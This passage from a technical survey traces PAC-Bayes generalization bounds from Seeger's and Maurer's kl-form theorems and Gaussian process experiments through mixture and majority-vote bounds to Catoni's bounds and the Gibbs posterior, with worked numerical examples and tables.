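The probability of k mistakes is the number of ways to place them among n examples times R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), so the unknown risk R cancels, leaving a sum over k from 0 to n. Dekel and Dvijotham (2011), in the lecture notes *PAC-Bayes Analysis*, observe that each term is the probability that a coin with heads probability k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. Each of the n + 1 terms is therefore at most 1, so the moment is at most n + 1.

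Markov's inequality and the change of measure then apply as before. Finally, because kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, the divergence between the averages r(ρ) and R(ρ) is at most the average of the divergences.

Seeger's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Gaussian Process Models* (2003), describes the bound as the sum of two terms. The first, ln((n + 1)/δ)/n, applies even to a "dumb" predictor that draws its hypotheses from the prior and learns nothing. The second, KL(ρ‖π)/n, is added when a posterior that depends on the sample replaces the prior. The thesis also extends the theorem from two outcomes to L outcomes, using the divergence between distributions over L outcomes. A learner can then bound false positives and false negatives separately, but ln(n + 1) in the bound becomes (L − 1) ln(n + 1).

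Counting each term in the moment as 1 is generous, because a coin seldom shows any one exact number of heads. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, estimated the terms with Stirling's formula for factorials and found that the moment is at most 2√n once n is at least 8. This gives

kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

For n = 1,000 the moment bound falls from 1,001 to 63. Maurer also showed that the theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because replacing a fractional loss with a coin toss of the same mean never decreases the moment.

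The moment is at least √n for the 0-1 loss, so estimating it more precisely can't remove the logarithm of n. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step and concludes that removing the √n, if possible, would take a quite different proof. Other authors had reduced or removed the logarithm by multiplying KL(ρ‖π) by a constant larger than 1. This loosens the bound overall when the divergence grows faster than ln n, which Maurer takes to be the usual situation in machine learning.

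Alquier derives several other PAC-Bayes bounds from Maurer's version. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call it the "Seeger–Langford bound" and use it as a starting point for newer bounds.

### From a divergence to a risk

The theorem bounds a divergence, which must be converted into a bound on R(ρ). As R rises from r towards 1, kl(r‖R) rises from 0 without limit, so exactly one value of R above r makes it equal to the right-hand side. That value is the upper bound on R(ρ), and a computer can find it by trial and error.

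In the numerical case, the ten classifiers have 5% training error and a divergence of 5.0 from the prior over 1,484 classifiers. With Seeger's constant, the right-hand side is (5.0 + 9.9)/1,000 = 0.0149. R = 10% gives a divergence of 0.0167, which is too large, and R = 9.5% gives 0.0140, which is too small. Narrowing the interval gives a risk bound of 9.7%. Maurer's constant reduces the right-hand side to 0.0121 and the risk bound to 9.1%. The equation also has a solution below r, so the theorem gives a lower limit on the Gibbs predictor's risk at the same confidence level, which is 2.1% with Seeger's constant.

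Both upper limits are well below the 14.2% from McAllester's Theorem 1 and the 12.2% from the union bound. But the comparison with the union bound is unfair, because the 12.2% relies on Hoeffding's inequality. Combining the Chernoff bound with a union bound over the 1,484 classifiers gives kl(r‖R) ≤ (7.3 + 3.0)/1,000, so the risk is at most 8.8%. The improvement in this example therefore comes from using kl to measure the gap between r and R. As with the square-root forms, PAC-Bayes gives a lower limit than the union bound only if the learner spreads the weight over more than about 63 equally good classifiers.

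Simpler formulas follow from lower limits on kl. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(r‖R) ≥ 2(R − r)². Dekel and Dvijotham prove it by holding R fixed and looking at the difference of the two sides as a function of r. The difference and its slope are both zero at r = R, and its second derivative is 1/(r(1 − r)) − 4, which is never negative because r(1 − r) is at most 1/4. So the difference is never negative either. Writing ε for the right-hand side of the theorem, Pinsker's inequality gives

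R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √(ε/2)

With Maurer's constant, this is the improved square-root bound from Shawe-Taylor's account, and it comes to 12.8% for the ten classifiers. The second derivative also shows that the loss is zero at r = 1/2 and grows without limit as r approaches 0.

A second inequality, kl(r‖R) ≥ (R − r)²/(2R) for R above r, keeps more of the information near zero and leads to

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + 2ε + √(2ε r(ρ))

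For the ten classifiers, this formula gives 10.9%. Seeger advises against using it in practice, since the exact inversion is easy, but it is useful for showing how the bound depends on the training error. As r(ρ) goes to 0, the square-root term vanishes, leaving a term proportional to ε, which shrinks roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

When the training error is zero, the bound can be inverted in closed form. Since kl(0‖R) = −ln(1 − R), it becomes R(ρ) ≤ 1 − exp(−ε), where the right-hand side is slightly less than ε. If the ten classifiers had made no mistakes, Maurer's form would give 1.2% and the square-root form 7.8%. With 2,000 examples and the same divergence, the bounds would be 0.6% and 5.6%.

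### Two sets of assumptions

Seeger wanted a guarantee of this kind for Bayesian classifiers, and the 2002 report uses different assumptions to build the classifier and to prove the guarantee. To build the classifier, Seeger uses the Bayesian assumptions that the model and prior express, as far as is feasible, everything the modeller believes about the unknown source of data. To prove the guarantee, Seeger uses the PAC assumptions that the sample consists of independent draws from one distribution, about which nothing else is known.

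Earlier analyses of Bayesian learning, by David Haussler, Manfred Opper, Peter Sollich and others, assumed that the data came from the model family or something close to it. This assumption allows stronger results, and the analyses often predict the error on new data accurately. Seeger objected that they can't give a guaranteed upper bound on that error, because the assumption may be false for the data at hand.

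Suppose a learner assumes that H contains the true classifier and that noise flips 5% of the labels. Under these assumptions, the predicted risk for a large sample is close to 5%. If every classifier in H is wrong at least 20% of the time, this prediction is far too low, and more data will not correct it. The PAC-Bayes bound starts from the training error, which for a large sample will also be near 20% or higher, so the bound will exceed 20%.

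The PAC assumptions can fail too. Langford calls independence the theory's only unverifiable assumption and notes that even daily weather satisfies it only approximately. Assuming independence is still much weaker than assuming that the model is correct.

### A Gaussian process as prior and posterior

Seeger's classifiers use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance of the function's values at x and x′. In Seeger's experiments the kernel decreases with the distance between x and x′, so the process favours smooth functions. Each function is a hypothesis that predicts one class where its value is positive and the other where it is negative.

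The prior π is a Gaussian process with mean zero. Because the labels are binary, the Bayes posterior is not Gaussian, and computing it exactly is infeasible. Practical methods approximate the posterior over the function's values at the n training inputs with a normal distribution, and use the prior to determine how the values elsewhere depend on these. The result is another Gaussian process, which Seeger takes as ρ.

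The divergence between two distributions over functions looks hard to compute. But given the function's values at the training inputs, ρ and π agree about its values everywhere else, so that part cancels in the ratio of ρ to π. Only the divergence between two n-dimensional normal distributions remains. Let K now stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, Σ for the posterior covariance, and Kα for the posterior mean. Then

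KL(ρ‖π) = ½ ln|Σ⁻¹K| + ½ tr(ΣK⁻¹) + ½ αᵀKα − n/2

The third term comes from moving the mean away from zero, and the others together come from changing the spread. With one training input, a prior variance of 1, and a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5, the divergence is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.60. The formula does not include the number of parameters, which is infinite for these models. Seeger remarks that replacing the true posterior with a Gaussian makes both the classifier practical and the bound computable.

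### Twos against threes

Seeger tested the bound at 99% confidence on the twos and threes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, shrinking each image to 8 by 8 pixels. The training pool had 12,089 images and the test set had 1,000. The kernel has two adjustable parameters, which must not depend on the training sample, so Seeger chose them using separate images from the pool, up to 2,000 per run.

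The experiments used two approximations to the posterior. The Laplace method centres a normal distribution on the posterior's peak. The sparse method builds its approximation from a tenth of the training examples, which it selects one by one. The errors below are for the Gibbs predictor, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | n | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500 | 3.6% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
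| Laplace | 1,000 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| Laplace | 2,000 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Laplace | 5,000 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| Laplace | 9,000 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Sparse | 5,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| Sparse | 9,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Each bound is about three to four times the test error. The bound for the sparse run with 5,000 examples implies a KL(ρ‖π) of about 140, while ln((n + 1)/δ) is only 13. Maurer's constant would therefore hardly change the bound, but relaxing the kl form with Pinsker's inequality would raise it from 6.7% to 13.9%.

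Other guarantees for similar classifiers were much looser on the same data. One was a compression bound, which applies when a learner could rebuild its final classifier from k of the n examples. It treats the remaining examples as a test set and adds a penalty for the number of ways to choose the k. For a deterministic version of the sparse classifier with 5,000 examples, this bound was 30.5% and the test error was 0.6%. For a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin, the bound was 25.1% and the test error was 0.5%.

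Margin bounds gave no information about the error rate. A well-known one falls below 100% only for samples of more than 34,816 examples. Herbrich and Graepel's bound does so only when the normalised margin is above about 0.9. The machine that Seeger trained to test it had a margin of 0.024, for which the formula gives 1,628%.

The compression bounds apply to deterministic classifiers, while 6.7% bounds the risk of the Gibbs predictor. Under a Gaussian process posterior, the sign of the mean function equals the majority vote, so its risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. The fair comparison is therefore 13.4%, still about half the best alternative. The evidence comes from one fairly easy task, though, and Seeger left harder ones to later work.

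Seeger was cautious about using the bound to choose between models. In six trials that varied one kernel parameter, the bound rose and fell with the test error, so picking the model with the lowest bound might have worked. But the theorem guarantees only that the bound lies above the risk, not that the two move together. Seeger recommended choosing the model with a method such as cross-validation, which tests on held-out parts of the data, and using the bound as a "safety net". Seeger also thought that setting aside images to fix the kernel was wasteful, and that a Bayesian would prefer to learn the kernel parameters from the training data.

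The deterministic classifiers also had lower test errors than the Gibbs predictors that the theorem covers. With the sparse method, classifying by the mean function gave a test error of 0.8% after 5,000 examples and 0.4% after 9,000, compared with 2.1% and 1.2% for the Gibbs predictor. The deterministic classifier still has the weaker guarantee, because its bound includes an extra factor of two. Seeger, like McAllester, listed a direct bound for it as an open problem.

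## 2001 to 2026: from random drawing to averaged predictors

The theorems of McAllester and Seeger bound R(ρ), the ρ-weighted average of the hypotheses' risks. A Bayesian who averages the hypotheses' predictions needs a bound on the risk of the averaged predictor, which can be much smaller than R(ρ). This predictor, f_ρ(x), is the ρ-weighted average of the predictions h(x), and its risk and empirical risk are R(f_ρ) and r(f_ρ).

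Two hypotheses forecast the toss of a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each hypothesis loses 0.04 on half the tosses and 0.64 on the other half, so its risk is 0.34. The Gibbs predictor, which draws one of them at random, has the same risk. The equally weighted mixture forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.25 on every toss. The difference in risk, 0.09, is the variance of the predictions, as in the introduction's example.

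Squared loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. McAllester's Theorem 1 is therefore valid for the mixture too. But with equal weights r(ρ) is 0.34 on every possible sample, so the theorem's limit stays above 0.34 however many tosses the learner sees. (A similar gap under log loss matters later, for the question of when minimising a bound gives Bayes' rule.)

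### Why a Bayesian averages hypotheses

Ron Meir and Tong Zhang set out to bound R(f_ρ) directly, first in *Data-Dependent Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Methods* (2002) and then at greater length in *Generalization Error Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Algorithms* (2003). They call the name PAC-Bayes "somewhat misleading" because an optimal Bayesian method averages hypotheses, while McAllester's analysis averages losses.

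Their argument comes from decision theory. Suppose there is a prior over a family of data distributions, and a learning algorithm is scored by its expected loss, averaged over the prior and over samples. The optimal algorithm computes the posterior over the distributions given the sample, mixes them with the posterior weights, and makes the prediction that would be best if the mixture were the true distribution. Under squared loss, the best prediction for a known distribution is the mean label given the input. If the distributions agree on how often each input occurs, the mean label under the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of the means under each distribution, so the optimal algorithm averages the predictors that would be best under each one. Otherwise the new input is itself evidence about which distribution is true, and the weights must also depend on it.

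Meir and Zhang also had a non-Bayesian reason to study such averages. Under certain conditions, Bayes predictors and their limits are essentially the only admissible ones, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well for every distribution and better for some. That result gives little information about a particular sample size or about data from outside the model. Meir and Zhang wanted a finite-sample guarantee that holds whether or not the model is correct.

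### A bound for the mixture itself

Their main bound for mixtures uses the KL divergence as its measure of complexity. It applies to a countable H and a prior π fixed in advance, and involves three constants:

- κ limits how fast the loss changes with the forecast: changing the forecast by t changes the loss by at most κt.
- Δ measures the size of the hypotheses' outputs, and is at most c if every output lies between −c and c.
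- τ limits how often very large losses occur, so the loss need not be bounded.

The learner also fixes two numbers in advance, g₀ > 0 and s > 1. Writing A_ρ for s × max(KL(ρ‖π), g₀), the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once,

R(f_ρ) ≤ r(f_ρ) + 2κΔ √(2A_ρ/n) + τ √( (4 ln log_s(s·A_ρ/g₀) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here κ and τ may depend on A_ρ. The proof begins with a fixed number A and the class F_A of all mixtures with KL(ρ‖π) at most A.

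Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Each example xᵢ gets a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Once the signs are drawn, we choose the function f in the class that maximises (1/n) × the sum of σᵢ f(xᵢ). The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over signs and samples. A single function has complexity 0, because it is fixed before the signs are drawn, and a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1.

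Noise-fitting matters because the gap between risk and empirical risk resembles the difference in average loss between two samples, with a second, imaginary sample standing in for the risk. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample changes nothing on average, and swapping at random multiplies the difference between their losses by a random sign. The worst gap in the class is therefore, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which is at most κ times that of the mixtures. Meir and Zhang also show that the worst gap rarely exceeds its average by much, which gives the term with ln(1/δ).

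To bound the complexity of F_A, they use the change-of-measure inequality from McAllester's proof, which they derive from convex duality. Let φ(h) be (λ/n) × the sum of σᵢ h(xᵢ), for any λ > 0. For every mixture in F_A,

(1/n) × the sum of σᵢ f_ρ(xᵢ) ≤ (1/λ) × [ A + ln( π-average of exp(φ) ) ]

The right-hand side doesn't depend on ρ, so it also limits the maximum over the class. Now average over the signs. Jensen's inequality moves this average inside the logarithm, and the average of exp(σa) over a random sign σ is at most exp(a²/2). If every output lies between −c and c, the π-average is then at most exp(λ²c²/2n), and

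complexity of F_A ≤ A/λ + λc²/2n

The best choice, λ = √(2An)/c, makes this c√(2A/n).

A learner doesn't know in advance how large KL(ρ‖π) will be, so the last step is a union bound over a grid of values, A₁ = g₀s, A₂ = g₀s² and so on. The i-th value gets a share 1/(i(i + 1)) of δ, and the shares sum to 1. After seeing the data, the learner uses the smallest value on the grid that is at least KL(ρ‖π). The theorem's formula rounds this value up slightly so that the grid doesn't appear in it.

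For two hypotheses and a uniform prior, KL(ρ‖π) is at most ln 2, so A = ln 2 covers every mixture and the coin example needs no grid. At δ = 0.05, the risk of the equal mixture is at most 0.41 after 1,000 tosses and 0.30 after 10,000, using κ = 2, c = 0.8 and the sharper last term that Meir and Zhang give for bounded losses. McAllester's theorem gives 0.42 and 0.37.

The constants are less favourable when the divergence is larger. Take a divergence of 5.0, as in the ten-classifier example, with 1,000 examples and an absolute loss on forecasts between 0 and 1. With g₀ = 1 and s = 2, the learner uses A = 8, and the bound adds 0.31 to the empirical loss. McAllester's bound adds 0.09, and the 2002 version, which has a constant of 130 in front of the divergence, would add 0.81. Meir and Zhang pointed out that their complexity term lacks McAllester's ln n, but with these constants that would only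 help beyond about 10⁷⁶ examples. Any practical gain has to come from the first term, which is the loss of the averaged predictor rather than the average loss of the individual predictors.

### Bagging, boosting and the best mixture

Neither the number of hypotheses nor the dimension of the inputs appears in the bound. Unlike Herbrich and Graepel's bound, it can therefore handle kernel methods that map inputs into very large spaces. A mixture can be far more complex than its members. If each hypothesis is a simple function of one weighted sum of the inputs, the mixture is a two-layer neural network, which can approximate almost any function. This added complexity affects the bound only through KL(ρ‖π).

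Since the bound holds for all ρ at once, the weights need not come from Bayes' rule. Meir and Zhang apply the bound to bagging, which trains each member of an ensemble on a random resample of the data, and to boosting, which adds members one at a time to correct earlier mistakes. An equal average of 100 members, each with a prior weight of one in a million, has a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The same proof works with other measures of complexity. For instance, if half the squared length of the weight vector replaces the KL divergence, the complexity again shrinks like 1/√n.

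A learner can also choose ρ by minimising the right-hand side, and Meir and Zhang prove an oracle inequality for the result. Write B(ρ) for the two terms that the bound adds to r(f_ρ), with δ/2 in place of δ, and ρ̂ for the minimiser. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f_ρ̂) ≤ the smallest value, over all ρ, of R(f_ρ) + 2B(ρ)

The risk of ρ̂ is at most its bound, which is at most the bound of any other ρ. For a ρ chosen without the data, r(f_ρ) exceeds R(f_ρ) by at most B(ρ) with high probability, which accounts for the factor 2. The benchmark is the best mixture, which has a risk of 0.25 in the coin example, whereas an oracle inequality for the Gibbs predictor could only guarantee a risk approaching 0.34.

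Meir and Zhang included no experiments but said that in preliminary tests the bounds tracked the test error well. They hoped for faster rates than 1/√n, and for a way to learn the complexity measure itself from the data. They also left open the case of optimal Bayesian procedures that are not mixtures, which bounds on mixtures do not cover. For example, under absolute loss the best forecast for a known coin is 1 if it favours heads and 0 if it favours tails. Suppose the posterior is uniform over three coins that land heads 60%, 60% and 10% of the time. The mixture averages the three best forecasts to get 2/3, but the average chance of heads is 43%, so the optimal forecast is 0. Its expected loss is 0.43, compared with 0.52 for the mixture.

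### Majority votes and the factor of two

The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite κ exists and the mixture bound doesn't apply directly. The oldest guarantee for a majority vote is that its error is at most 2R(ρ), which Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, call a folk theorem. It follows from applying Markov's inequality to W, the posterior weight of the classifiers that get a particular example wrong. The average of W over examples is R(ρ), and the vote errs only where W is at least 1/2.

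The factor of two can't be improved without more information. If 51 of 100 equally weighted classifiers err on the same tenth of the inputs and none err elsewhere, the Gibbs risk is 5.1% and the vote's risk is 10%. But this requires narrow majorities to err on the same inputs. According to Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, the vote is usually better than the Gibbs predictor. This was true of Seeger's digit classifiers. The factor also doubles the training error in the bound, and more data won't remove that. If the Gibbs predictor errs on 20% of the sample, the bound stays above 40% for any n.

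### Margins

The 0-1 loss is the same for a 51-to-49 vote as for a unanimous one, but the margin differs. The margin of an example is the weight of the classifiers that are right minus the weight W of those that are wrong, or 1 − 2W. In 1998, Robert Schapire and colleagues used margins to explain why boosting sometimes keeps improving on new data after its training error reaches zero. Their explanation was that the margins on the training examples continue to grow. They bounded the vote's risk by the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most θ, plus a term of order √(ln|H| ln n / θ²n), where |H| is the number of classifiers.

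Langford and colleagues replaced ln|H| with KL(ρ‖π) in 2001. Their proof approximates the vote by a small committee. Draw N classifiers from ρ and average their votes equally. By Hoeffding's inequality, the committee's margin on any example differs from the full vote's by more than θ/2, in a given direction, with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8). So if the full vote is wrong, the committee nearly always has a margin below θ/2, and if the full vote has a margin above θ, the committee nearly always has one above θ/2. The committee is a random draw, so McAllester's theorem applies to it, with committees drawn from π as the prior and a divergence of N × KL(ρ‖π). The vote's risk is then at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus

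2 exp(−Nθ²/8) + √( (N·KL(ρ‖π) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + 3 ln(N + 1) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

A larger committee makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With a divergence of 5.0, θ = 0.5 and the N that Langford and colleagues recommend, the two terms add up to 62 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 8 points for 100,000. If the learner fixes θ in advance, Meir and Zhang's method gives 56 and 6 points. It replaces the 0-1 loss with a larger loss that falls linearly from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin θ, so κ = 1/θ.

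Replacing ln|H| with KL(ρ‖π) also changes which weights the bound favours. The 1998 bound favours only large margins, and in earlier experiments maximising them had led to overfitting. The 2001 bound also favours spreading weight evenly over many classifiers. Langford and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 features, each of which agreed with the label 75% of the time, so that the correct solution was to weight every feature equally. With few examples, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost put all its weight on one feature that fit perfectly by chance, giving a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2. A Gibbs posterior spread its weight and kept the divergence low.

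For linear classifiers, Langford and Shawe-Taylor found a posterior whose majority vote is the original classifier. The prior is a standard normal distribution over weight vectors. The posterior matches it in every direction except that of the learned weights, where it keeps only the upper tail of the normal curve. Only that direction contributes to the divergence, so the divergence does not depend on the dimension. For a margin γ on every training example, with inputs and weights of length at most 1, the divergence is roughly 9/(2γ²) plus a logarithm. At γ = 0.25, the bound on the Gibbs risk falls below 100% at around 100 examples and below 50% at around 200. The bound on the classifier's own risk is twice as large. They also proved a bound without this factor of two, which is better when the training error is large, and hoped for one theorem that would do well for both small and large training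 error.

For finite classes, the question of the best possible margin bound is now nearly closed. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, proved an upper bound that matches the known lower bound up to a constant, except perhaps for extremely large samples. If L is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most θ, the main term is of order

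√( L · ln(e/L) · ln|H| / θ²n )

The previous best bound had ln n in place of ln(e/L). With a million examples and L = 10%, that made the term about twice as large as necessary. The proof also uses random committees, but keeps two negative terms that Schapire and colleagues dropped. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to compute a bound for a particular classifier. It also uses ln|H| instead of the divergence.

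### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

The Gibbs risk is the average of W, and it contains no information about whether the classifiers err on the same examples. The average of W² does. It equals the probability that two classifiers drawn independently from ρ both err on a new example, which Masegosa and colleagues call the tandem loss, T. Applying Markov's inequality to W² instead of W gives their second-order bound:

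risk of the vote ≤ 4T

Alexandre Lacasse and colleagues had already used both averages in the C-bound, which follows from a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. If R(ρ) is below 1/2,

risk of the vote ≤ (T − R(ρ)²) / (T − R(ρ) + 1/4)

The numerator is the variance of W. The bound is small when about the same share of the classifiers is wrong on nearly every example and that share is well below half. The table works out four cases with equal weights, as if R(ρ) and T were known exactly.

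| Classifiers | Vote's risk | 2R(ρ) | 4T | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, each wrong on a different third of inputs | 0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 0% |
| 100, each wrong 20% of the time, independently | about 0% | 40% | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| 100, of which 51 err on the same tenth | 10% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 100 identical, wrong 10% of the time | 10% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

The C-bound is never worse than 4T. With two classes, T equals R(ρ) minus half the probability that two classifiers drawn from ρ disagree. Both bounds are therefore tighter than 2R(ρ) when two random classifiers disagree more often than one errs, and looser when they disagree less often. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so a learner with plenty of unlabelled data can use it to help estimate T.

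Masegosa and colleagues bound T from a sample by applying Seeger's bound, with Maurer's constant, to pairs of classifiers. The divergence doubles to 2KL(ρ‖π) because both members of a pair come from ρ. For the ten classifiers with 5% training error and 1,000 examples, doubling the Gibbs limit of 9.1% gives a first-order bound of 18.2%. The second-order bound is 12.4% if no two of the ten err on the same training example, and 40% if all ten make identical mistakes.

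The experiments were less favourable than the independent case would suggest. Masegosa and colleagues trained random forests, which are majority votes of decision trees, on 16 datasets, with 100 equally weighted trees in each forest. The second-order bound was the tightest on five datasets, and in most cases the factor-of-two bound was tighter. Part of the reason is that less data is available for testing pairs of trees than single trees. Each tree trains on a random resample and can be tested on the roughly 37% of examples it didn't see, but only about 14% are new to both trees in a pair. The C-bound has the further problem that its denominator is hard to estimate.

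The second-order bound was more useful for choosing the weights. Minimising the factor-two bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees and made the forest considerably worse on new data, on every dataset. That bound gives no credit for trees whose mistakes cancel, which, as *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) puts it, is "the main power of the majority vote". Minimising the second-order bound spread the weight over many trees and typically did no harm. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the version suited to minimisation. For all ρ and all λ between 0 and 2, with t for the tandem loss on the sample,

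risk of the vote ≤ 4 × [ t/(1 − λ/2) + (2KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/2)n) ]

### Guarantees for one fixed vote

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from an equation instead of an inequality. Let a be the Gibbs risk on the inputs where the vote is right, and b the Gibbs risk on the inputs where it is wrong. The overall Gibbs risk is a mix of a and b in proportion to how often the vote is right and wrong, so

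risk of the vote = (R(ρ) − a) / (b − a)

Since b is at least 1/2 and a is at least 0, the worst case is 2R(ρ). Any better lower limit on a or b gives a tighter guarantee. With three equally weighted classifiers, for example, a wrong vote means at least two are wrong, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. For a vote chosen after seeing the data, the limits on a and b must hold with certainty, and good limits are computationally hard to find when there are many unequal weights. In experiments, their bounds for single classifiers were up to twice as tight as those of popular baselines, though the classifier was sometimes less accurate.

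Bastian and colleagues (2026) instead build on an idea from Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues (2021), who put the prior and posterior on the weights of the vote. Each draw is then a complete majority vote, and Seeger's bound limits the average risk of these votes without any factor of two. But the predictor still draws a new vote for every input. Bastian and colleagues draw one set of weights w and keep it. Writing P and Q for the prior and posterior densities over weights, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

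kl( r(vote) ‖ R(vote) ) ≤ ( ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The bound uses the log-ratio at the drawn weights instead of the KL divergence, which is the average of that log-ratio over Q. The guarantee holds for a single draw, but not if the learner draws repeatedly and keeps the vote with the best bound.

The table gives their results on four two-class datasets, where each classifier in the vote compares one feature with a threshold. Each cell shows the bound at 95% confidence and then the test error, averaged over ten runs. Every method minimised its own bound.

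| Dataset | Factor of two | Second-order | New random vote each time | One fixed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.3% / 4.6% | 21.0% / 4.6% | 4.7% / 1.3% | 6.0% / 1.9% |
| CodRNA | 49.5% / 23.5% | 60.6% / 22.9% | 15.9% / 12.8% | 18.2% / 14.7% |
| Splice | 54.7% / 22.3% | 63.7% / 12.8% | 32.1% / 14.4% | 29.3% / 10.1% |
| Adult | 46.9% / 22.1% | 53.3% / 17.0% | 24.8% / 22.3% | 26.8% / 24.1% |

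Fixing the vote raises the bound by one to three points on three of the datasets and lowers it on Splice. The second-order bound is looser than the factor-of-two bound on all nine two-class datasets tested, but tighter on a handwritten-digit dataset where the voters are the trees of a random forest.

On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, test errors differ between methods, although Bastian and colleagues describe them as comparable. The fixed vote had a test error of 24.1% in all ten runs, about the share of people in the dataset who earn that much, so it probably predicted "no" for everyone. The method that minimised the second-order bound had an error of 17.0%, although its guarantee of 53.3% was too high to be useful.

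## 2003 to 2026: Catoni's bounds, the Gibbs posterior and excess risk

When McAllester minimised the square-root bound over ρ, the answer was a Gibbs posterior whose λ depended on that posterior's own divergence, and the bound could have several local minima. Olivier Catoni removed the difficulty by fixing λ before the data arrive. Alquier traces the simplest version to a 2003 preprint of Catoni's. For any λ > 0 and any prior π chosen in advance, and any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once,

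R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The proof is McAllester's with a simpler exponential moment. For one hypothesis h, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of exp(λ[R(h) − r(h)]) over samples to exp(λ²/8n). The other steps are the same as before, and the change of measure, with φ(h) = λ[R(h) − r(h)], gives

λ[R(ρ) − r(ρ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + λ²/8n + ln(1/δ)

and dividing by λ gives the theorem. There is no ln n, because the gap enters the exponent directly instead of squared. In exchange, the bound now has a parameter that someone has to set.

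### An exact minimiser

With λ fixed, the learner wants the ρ that makes r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ smallest. Let ρ_λ be the Gibbs posterior, with weights π(h)·exp(−λ r(h))/Z, where Z is the π-average of exp(−λ r(h)). Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ − (ln Z)/λ

Only the first term on the right depends on ρ. It is zero at ρ_λ and positive everywhere else, so the Gibbs posterior is the only minimiser. Any other choice of ρ loosens the bound by KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ.

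In the numerical case, the learner's ρ is uniform over ten classifiers with 50 mistakes each. Suppose the other 1,474 make 60 mistakes each, and take λ = 287. Each of the others then gets only 5.7% as much weight as each of the ten, but together they hold 89% of the Gibbs posterior. The average training error rises to 5.9%, but the divergence falls sharply, and the bound improves from 11.4% to 10.6%. If the others had made 150 mistakes each, their weight would be negligible and the Gibbs posterior would be almost the same as the learner's ρ.

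In the physics version of this formula, 1/λ is the temperature and −(ln Z)/λ is the free energy. Catoni uses these terms throughout, and λ is often called the inverse temperature.

### Setting λ

Each extra training mistake divides a hypothesis's weight by exp(λ/n). As λ goes to 0, this factor goes to 1 and the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior. As λ goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the hypotheses with the fewest mistakes, which is empirical risk minimisation with ties weighted by the prior. The bound is useless at both extremes, because (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ grows without limit as λ goes to 0, and λ/(8n) does so as λ goes to infinity.

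The terms λ/8n and (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ are equal at λ = √(8n(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))), where they add up to √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/2n). This is why λ of order √n is the default. The first term would not shrink as n grows if λ were proportional to n, and the second would not shrink if λ were constant.

For the ten classifiers, KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) is 8.0, so the best λ is 253 and the bound is 11.3%. But this choice of λ depends on the divergence, which the learner knows only after seeing the data, and the theorem requires λ to be fixed beforehand. There are two ways to solve this problem.

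One option is to guess λ. For a posterior that puts all its weight on one classifier, the best λ is √(8n ln(1,484/δ)) = 287, which the learner can compute in advance. At λ = 287, the bound for the ten classifiers is 11.4%, close to the best bound. A λ that is too large or too small by a factor of 2 makes the margin only 25% wider.

The other is a union bound over a grid of values, which lets the learner pick the best value on the grid. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(G/δ) for a grid of G values. A grid of every whole number from 1 to 1,000 gives 13.6% for the ten classifiers. Alquier credits John Langford and Rich Caruana with a grid of the powers of e up to n, which needs only seven values and gives 12.5%. The size of this second grid grows like ln n, so the extra ln G grows only like ln ln n.

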